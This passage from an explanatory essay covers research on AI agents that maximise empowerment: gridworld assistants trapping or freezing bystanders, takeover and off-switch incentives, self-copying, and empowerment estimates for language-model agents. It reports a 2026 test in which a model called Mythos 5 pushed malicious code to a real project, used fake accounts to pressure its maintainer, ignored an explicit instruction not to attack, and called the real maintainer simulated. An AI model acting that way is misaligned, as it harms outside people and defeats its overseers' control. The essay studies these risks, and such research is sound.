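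Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goals to make 110 variations of the grid for the assistant that could push and pull. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96 per cent. In the four exceptions, a goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't close the hallway by pushing the box across it.

That figure comes from 110 variations that all had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. It shows that the trap worked almost wherever people wanted to go, but not how common such traps are. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that disempowerment in their grids required a bottleneck.

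### Four hundred random layouts

The revised version of the paper gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random five-by-five layouts and measured empowerment over three steps. They again varied what the assistant could do, and compared two objectives, the user's empowerment and goal inference, in which the assistant works out what the user is trying to reach and helps them reach it.

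These are the shares of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| Assistant's objective | Has to be next to a box to move it (two conditions) | Can move any box | Can move any box and freeze the bystander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's empowerment | 43%, 56% | 31% | 27% |
| Goal inference | 49%, 61% | 58% | 96% |

The caption of the original table refers to the user by mistake, but the rates are for the bystander.

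Goal inference had the higher rate in every condition, so the problem also affects objectives that take account of a person's goals. The first version tested only objectives that ignore people's goals and presented the problem as a weakness of those objectives. It also suggested that combining empowerment with goal inference might help. The table gives little reason to expect that, at least if the assistant infers only the user's goals, because it can know exactly what the user wants and still ignore everyone else.

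Greater capability didn't always make things worse. Under the empowerment objective, the rate was lower for an assistant that could move any box than for one that had to stand next to a box to move it. The assistant that could move any box had no body to block anyone with, and it may have had more ways to free the user without closing off another part of the grid.

### How the bystander lost out

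The assistant harmed the bystander in four ways, the simplest of which was standing on the bystander's goal. A person in the middle of an empty five-by-five grid can reach 21 cells within three steps, which gives them an empowerment of 4.39 bits. If a robot parks on one of the outermost of those cells, they can still reach the other 20 and lose only 0.07 bits. If that cell is their goal, they also lose their whole reward. Empowerment counts all reachable cells equally, so it can fall only slightly when a person loses something important.

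Second, the assistant created a bottleneck by moving boxes out of the user's way to places where they narrowed the bystander's route, as it had in the hallway. A short horizon makes this easy to underestimate too, because a barrier doesn't reduce the bystander's measured empowerment until they are within three steps of it.

In other layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there. The assistant resembles the agent that had no reason to help its neighbour out of the well. Leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment here only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the boxes. Someone who thinks an assistant owes a bystander nothing beyond leaving them alone might not count these cases as disempowerment.

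The last way was freezing, the clearest case of trapping a person. In the first version, a freeze lasted four steps, longer than the three-step horizon used for the random layouts, so a frozen person had no empowerment at all when the freeze began.

### Why freezing depended on the objective

Adding the power to freeze a person raised the rate from 58 to 96 per cent under goal inference but lowered it from 31 to 27 per cent under the empowerment objective, most likely because a frozen person is also an obstacle.

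An assistant that has inferred the user's goal needs to keep only one route clear. Freezing a bystander anywhere off that route stops them from wandering onto it, which protects the user's reward and has no downside for the assistant. Once the route is clear, the assistant may have no better action available than freezing the bystander.

An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment counts every cell the user could reach. Suppose the user is on open floor with the bystander in the next cell to the east. If the assistant freezes the bystander there, the user can reach four cells in one step instead of five, so the user's empowerment is 2 bits instead of 2.32. The assistant would do better to let the bystander walk away. Freezing helps only if the bystander is already out of the way or would otherwise interfere, as they could in the first version's hallway. The assistant also doesn't move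 a box during any step it spends freezing someone.

The rise to 96 per cent is too large to be chance. The fall from 31 to 27 per cent is small enough to be chance, so it is not good evidence that giving an empowerment-maximising assistant power over a bystander protects the bystander.

### What a rate near one half shows

Several of the rates are close to 50 per cent, which is roughly what we would expect if helping the user had no systematic effect on the bystander. If rearranging the boxes for the user were equally likely to leave the bystander slightly better off or slightly worse off than with a random assistant, the bystander would come out worse in about half of the layouts.

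Even if each rate came from all 400 layouts, sampling error could move it by about five percentage points in either direction, so the rate of 49 per cent is indistinguishable from one half. The rates of 56, 58 and 61 per cent are somewhat above one half, and only the 96 per cent for goal inference with freezing is far above it.

One half isn't always the right benchmark, however. If the bystander's empowerment didn't change in 40 per cent of layouts, an assistant with no bias would make them worse off in only 30 per cent. A rate of 31 per cent would then be neutral rather than reassuring. To find a bias in either direction, we would need to compare the number of layouts where the bystander lost empowerment with the number where they gained it.

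The benchmark also depends on how a case is defined. In an appendix to the first version, Yang and colleagues labelled a layout "disempowered" if the user's empowerment rose during training and the bystander's fell. If these changes were independent and equally likely to happen or not, both would occur in a quarter of layouts. But a trained assistant should nearly always raise the user's empowerment, so the expected rate moves back towards one half.

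That label applied to any fall, however small, so a tiny fall counted as much as complete confinement. The rates for the random layouts also count cases without measuring how much each bystander lost. An assistant that took a hundredth of a bit from bystanders in 60 per cent of layouts would have a worse rate than one that completely confined them in 30 per cent.

The harm is still real. In the hand-built hallway, the assistant shut in the bystander, who then earned less reward, and it could have avoided this without making the user worse off. The random layouts support the conclusion that such harm is possible in many ordinary arrangements and that its frequency depends heavily on the assistant's objective and powers, but not that helping one person usually harms another.

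### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to make the assistant care about the bystander too. In the first version, Yang and colleagues tested a joint objective that adds the two people's empowerment together:

E_joint = I(A_U; S_U) + I(A_B; S_B)

A_U and S_U are the user's actions and later state, and A_B and S_B are the bystander's. The program calculates both terms as if each person chose all their actions equally often, which can make the figures lower than true empowerment. For example, a person in a corner with five possible moves has a true empowerment of 1.58 bits over one step, but the program calculates 1.37 because three of the moves leave them where they are.

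Yang and colleagues credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose team bonus would have included the assistant's own influence. Yang and colleagues' sum instead counts only what the two people can do, so the assistant can't raise its score just by making itself more powerful.

In the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose during training with the joint objective in 52 per cent and didn't change significantly in the other 48 per cent. The bystander also earned more reward than with the original assistant, but the user earned less. In the original hand-built grid, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

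The appendix, however, lists 51 layouts in which the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 in which the assistant still disempowered them. Since 55 is 52 per cent of these 106 layouts, the main text may have swapped the two percentages.

The gains were also modest. In the layouts where the bystander improved, their empowerment was 2.08 per cent higher than with a random assistant. In the others, it was 0.59 per cent lower, which could have been chance. The main text reports an effect size of 0.78, meaning the improvement was 0.78 times the typical spread of results. An improvement can be large by that standard but small in practice if results vary little. The joint objective mostly kept the bystander from losing freedom and did little to give them more.

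The earlier conference abstract reported that Yang and colleagues had developed extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later results show that the joint objective can protect a bystander, but that this may reduce the help the user gets.

### Who should pay for the protection?

Protecting the bystander doesn't always require helping the user less. In the hallway, as in the five-cell corridor, a very small weight on the bystander's empowerment would have been enough to break the tie. The joint objective weighted the bystander and the user equally, so the assistant had a reason to help the user less whenever the bystander would gain slightly more than the user lost.

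Equal weights become harder to justify as the number of people grows. With nine bystanders, the assistant will refuse to give the user 1.5 bits if doing so would take 0.2 bits from each bystander, because their combined loss is 1.8 bits. It would then be working mainly for people who hadn't asked for its help. It would also need to know what each of them could do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic.

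Equal weights also don't guarantee anyone a minimum of freedom. Like the team bonus, the sum is higher if the user can reach 16 states and the bystander can reach only one than if they can reach three each.

That trade would lower the score under the formula that Heitzig and Potham derive for combining people's power. If their inequality setting is 1 and people can achieve their outcomes with certainty, the score is 0.58 when two people can each reach three states and −0.09 when one can reach 16 and the other can reach one. However, the formula gives a user no priority over a bystander, so an assistant that followed it might spend its time helping its buyer's neighbour, if the neighbour had fewer options.

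Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to redistribute power between people in some situations and say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable. They didn't study how one person's power affects what others can do, which could matter here because a user with more options may use them to block a bystander. However, they expect their agent to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others.

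A designer could instead limit the assistant to maximising the user's empowerment without ever reducing the bystander's below what it would be if the assistant did nothing. In the hallway example, this rule would make the assistant step aside, and the user would lose nothing. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar limit on total human power, but warn that it might be impossible to satisfy. If a corridor has room for only one person and both need to get through, the assistant may be unable to help either of them without briefly breaking the rule. The designer would also have to decide whether to measure the bystander's loss over three steps or over a whole afternoon.

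### If the assistant served itself

The condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem also applies to a self-empowering agent if we replace the user's empowerment with the agent's own, though they didn't test such an agent. Everyone else is then a bystander. They lose freedom if the actions that give the agent more options tend to leave them with fewer, and they may gain it if those actions tend to make more of the environment accessible to everyone.

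The percentages don't apply to a self-empowering robot, because it would go to different places. An assistant whose only objective is to help the user loses nothing by parking in a dead end or on someone's goal. A self-empowering robot would avoid dead ends and keep to open areas, where it might be in more people's way. It would also have a reason to keep boxes where it could still move them, if it could sense their positions.

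Such a robot could be more likely to freeze people than to remove them. In the five-cell corridor, a robot that could sense the person had a reason not to remove them, because removal was permanent and used up an option. A freeze wears off after a few steps, so the person would still be there and the robot could freeze them again. It would therefore have little reason not to freeze someone who was about to get in its way.

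## What can gridworlds and games show about powerful AI systems?

Most of the evidence so far comes from gridworlds with a few dozen cells, while the worry about takeover concerns systems that act in the real world. Researchers have long used small worlds to look for unsafe behaviour, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is a well-known set of them. A failure in such a test is informative because a program that misbehaves in a simple world is unlikely to do better in a complex one. A pass is weaker evidence, since a larger world may offer ways to do harm that the small one left out.

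An experiment might support the claim that a behaviour is possible, that a particular mechanism causes it, that it is common, or that it will occur in powerful systems. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

One case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and a gridworld can supply it as well as any experiment because we can list every state and check the result by hand. The robot in the five-cell corridor had no reason to avoid trapping the person once it looked three steps ahead, so an agent that maximises its own freedom of action will not always leave other people theirs. The two disks that pulled in an object together show that such agents do not always dominate.

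To show what causes a behaviour, researchers have to change one thing and keep everything else the same, which is easy in a small simulated world where they can restart from exactly the same position. When Shah and colleagues changed one pendulum's objective, for example, it began using its strength to help its neighbour stand. But a mechanism operates elsewhere only if its conditions hold there too. The pendulums were joined by a tendon they couldn't detach, and people are rarely bound to a stronger neighbour in that way.

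A claim about how common something is depends on the population sampled. Yang and colleagues' 400 random layouts are a sample of the layouts their program generates. Another 4,000 would reduce the sampling error but would not make the layouts any more like a real setting such as a hospital ward.

Whether a powerful AI system would dominate or trap people depends on facts that no gridworld or game contains, including the system's objective, what it can do and who can stop it. An experiment can still change our estimate if researchers repeat it with weaker and stronger agents and the effect grows or shrinks steadily. Shah and colleagues did this by varying torque, which is only one kind of strength.

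### What the small worlds leave out

In most of the gridworlds, the programmer gives the agent an exact model of its surroundings. An agent that has to learn this model will make mistakes, and taking control from people may require a plan that works the first time. The agent should therefore be less likely to dominate people deliberately while it is learning, although it may trap someone by accident. As its model improves, this difference from an agent given an exact model disappears.

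An agent may also have to learn to estimate its own freedom, and its estimate can be wrong. Ji and colleagues found that when movement is continuous, a program can assign an agent enormous empowerment for skills that barely change anything, because the program learns to detect tiny differences. They added random noise to the training data to prevent this. We don't know whether a powerful agent with a faulty estimate would be more dangerous to people or would spend its time on differences that nobody else cares about.

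Short horizons hide some reasons for conflict. Suppose a person will switch the agent off in 50 steps, and that until then it has the same empowerment at every step. Being switched off costs it a share γ⁵⁰ of its total discounted empowerment:

| Discount factor γ | Share lost |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

A far-sighted agent therefore has much more to gain by disarming the person. But it can also consider help it will need later, as the climbers on Capdepuy's mountain would have had to. Longer horizons make dominance more likely where people can stop the agent, and less likely where it will depend on them. The overall effect of longer horizons is unknown.

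The simulated people were mostly passive. The pet moved at random, Harris and Suo froze the person's policy, and Yang and colleagues' bystander kept to a policy learned alongside an assistant that acted at random. Real people can leave, call for help or change the locks, which makes dominance less likely if the agent is only slightly stronger than they are. For a much stronger agent the effect is unknown, because people who can respond can also interfere, and the possibility of interference reduces the agent's empowerment even if nobody interferes.

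The designer also chooses what counts as a state. In the five-cell corridor, sensing the person gave the robot a reason to keep them alive and preserve its ability to remove them, instead of removing them. Including more in an agent's states could therefore make it less likely to kill people but more likely to dominate them. If a system learns its own description of the world, its designers may not know which of these two outcomes to expect.

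Most of the simulated agents also lack four abilities or vulnerabilities that a powerful AI system might have:

| What the simulations leave out | What it would change | Effect on dominance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | The agent could hide its plans, or make people believe they have fewer options than they do | More likely |
| Bargaining | The agent could get space and resources by agreement | Less likely, if each side can hold the other to the agreement |
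| Copying itself | Losing a fight would no longer cost the agent everything | More likely, if it counts a copy's options as its own |
| Being switched off | The agent would gain by disarming people, but they could stop it before it did | Unknown |

Copying removes much of the caution that comes from the logarithm. In the earlier takeover example, the agent had 10 bits, stood to gain one, and needed a 91 per cent chance of success because failure would leave it with nothing. If a backup with 9 bits would survive the failure, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The backup would not lower the threshold for an agent that regarded its copies as rivals.

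A few studies include an off switch, such as those by Salge and Polani and by Heitzig and Potham. But neither of these two had a real person try to reach the switch while the agent tried to stop them.

### A self-empowering agent in a larger world

Unlike the gridworld agents, the agent that Ji and colleagues trained to play Crafter learns from experience instead of starting with a model of the game, and it sees only part of its world. At each step, it receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions.

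Like the program that controlled the ant, the agent has one part that seeks options and another that uses them. Its options are skills, which are ways of behaving that can respond to events along the way. To estimate how many skills a state offers, a program called a classifier compares the agent's starting state with a later one and tries to identify the skill it was using:

average of log₂ [q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)] ≤ E(s₀)

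Here z is the skill, p(z) is the chance of choosing it, s₀ is the starting state, s₊ is the later state, and q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct skill. If eight skills are equally likely and the classifier always identifies the right one, the average is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all eight skills lead to the same outcome, the classifier can only guess, and the average is zero. In Crafter, the skills vary continuously and each is described by 16 numbers, but the principle is the same.

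In each game, the part of the agent that seeks empowerment acts for 100 steps, and then the agent carries out one randomly chosen skill for up to 900 more. In the first phase of one published game, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Depending on the skill, it then made a pickaxe, built a furnace or defeated an enemy.

The program's discount factor of 0.95 means it looks ahead 20 steps on average, compared with three steps in Yang and colleagues' random layouts. But during training, the researchers copied states of the game and tried new skills from the copies, which is help no agent could get in the real world. This let the program learn what different choices led to from exactly the same situation.

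These results best support the first of the four claims, that such behaviour is possible. Ji and colleagues show the agent altering its surroundings in all five training runs, but they selected the games they show, so we can't tell from those games how often the agent does this.

Some of the agent's competence depends on early exploration. The formula for the skill reward includes a correction that makes it a valid estimate of empowerment but discourages exploration. The main version of the agent, which unlocked seven or eight achievements, trained without the correction at first and then phased it in. When the correction was applied throughout, the agent unlocked far fewer. When it was never applied, the agent unlocked more than nine, but the reward was no longer a valid estimate of empowerment. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is better at maximising its freedom.

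Crafter also can't show how such an agent would treat people. Its zombies and skeletons attack the player, so killing them removes a threat. The game has no peaceful neighbours who might trade with the agent or accidentally get in its way, and the researchers measured only the agent's freedom.

People may seek empowerment in games too. Brändle and colleagues (2023) and Lidayan and colleagues (2025) have studied its role in human play, and Ji and colleagues cite the Lidayan study as an explanation of how children explore. If this is right, wanting more options is an ordinary part of learning and doesn't by itself make someone dominate others. But children have other motives and usually play with others of similar strength, so their play can't show how a much stronger agent with no other motive would behave.

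### How much empowerment do language models have?

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the freedom of action of language models that browse websites or use software tools, which are closer to the systems in use. They estimated effective empowerment by contrastive learning, as in the Overcooked study, but first converted text into lists of numbers so that two descriptions of the same situation counted as nearly the same.

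Song and colleagues estimated agents' empowerment in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate it directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, the agents' effective empowerment in the gridworld fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

The next experiment tested four models on simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment generally performed better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficult part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page.

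In the most relevant test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, given a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but this estimate can.) Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps in the score to detect an agent that is gaining control over more of a system than its operators intended.

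But a high score doesn't show that an agent is seeking control. Logging in, for example, was part of the task. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one model scored well partly because it left for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs, while failing at its task. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because their varied invalid requests produced many different error messages.

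Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also misses indirect influence over what others believe and decide, so an agent that dominated people by persuading or deceiving them might not have an unusually high score. They warn that developers could use the measure to make agents more capable, and that optimising for empowerment could lead to unsafe exploration. A language model trained to optimise for empowerment would be a self-empowering agent, unlike the models they tested.

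### Harm in pursuit of a task

Developers mostly train current AI systems to complete tasks and give answers that people rate highly, not to keep their own options open. These systems can still take power from people, as a test in July 2026 showed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, asked a model called Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test deliberately allowed internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, the model's developer. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

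In the most serious case, the AI system submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. After about four additions, the model, when asked directly, usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked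 in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

This is evidence of harmful task pursuit, but hardly any evidence of a drive for freedom. The model had a task, and the attack was a way to complete it. We can compare the two explanations by how strongly each predicts what happened:

odds of a drive after the attack = odds before × P(attack | drive) / P(attack | task pursuit alone)

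Suppose a model with a drive for freedom would attack in 25 per cent of such runs, and a model that only pursued its task would attack in 20 per cent. If the odds that a model had the drive were 1 to 100 before a run, an attack would raise them to only 1.25 to 100. A model that took access it had no use for, or kept access after finishing its task, would be much better evidence of the drive.

The incident fits Bostrom's account better, since the model sought influence over someone as a means to an end. It also shows that a system can try to override a person's decision without valuing its own freedom.

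Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification it gave, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may act as it would in a test, so they recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model mentions in its reasoning that it is in a simulation.

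Good behaviour in tests is becoming harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised too often that they were simulated. They also think that a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. Gridworld agents can't suspect this. As systems become more capable, passing a test in a small artificial world will be weaker evidence that they would behave well outside it.

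### An experiment that would test the question directly

None of these studies puts a capable self-empowering agent beside real people and measures how much freedom they lose. Researchers could do this in a shared version of Crafter, with volunteers controlling one character and the agent controlling another. They would need to vary several things independently:

| What varies | Settings |
| --- | --- |
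| Agent's objective | Its own empowerment, or game achievements |
| Added weight on the person's empowerment | 0, 0.01 or 1 |
| Agent's strength | From as fast as the person to eight times as fast |
| Resources | Plenty for both, or one source of water and one of ore |
| Off switch | Absent, or present where either can reach it |

The scarcity setting matters because, without scarcity, an agent that has found a good position may stay there and not interfere with anyone. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar environment, in which limited resources prevent agents from settling into one stable pattern of behaviour. A text channel would let the two sides bargain, but it would also let the agent deceive. In some games, the agent could also keep a backup of itself.

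Trapping and dominance need separate measurements. For trapping, the researchers would compare the person's empowerment without the agent to their empowerment with it:

loss = E(person, no agent) − E(person, agent present)

For dominance, they would start from the same position and replace the agent with two others that had the same body and tools. One would try to give the person as many options as possible, and the other as few as possible, while the person did their best to keep their options open:

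dependence = E(person, most helpful agent) − E(person, most hostile agent)

A guard who holds the only key but leaves the door open causes the prisoner no loss, yet the prisoner depends heavily on the guard. The researchers should calculate both loss and dependence over short and long horizons.

If the pursuit of freedom itself causes dominance, people should lose more freedom around the self-empowering agent than around an equally skilled agent that pursues achievements, and the gap should widen as the agents get stronger. The weights would distinguish harm by indifference from harm by incentive. A weight of 0.01 should prevent most harm by indifference, because it is enough to break a tie. Harm that continues at 0.01 but stops at 1 is probably harm by incentive.

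The researchers should generate many worlds at random and publish the results for all of them. If 300 worlds in one condition produced no trapping, the true rate for worlds of that kind would probably be below 1 per cent. That rate would apply only to Crafter, but we could learn more about powerful systems from a steady trend across the strength settings than from the rate at any one setting.

A second version could use language models in a network with no internet connection. The researchers would train one copy of a model to complete tasks and another to increase its own estimated empowerment. They would then give both copies an achievable task and the chance to obtain passwords that the task didn't require. A model that pursues only the task has no reason to collect the passwords or to refuse to give up its access afterwards. The researchers would have to make giving up access effortless,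 so that they didn't mistake carelessness for an attempt to keep it.
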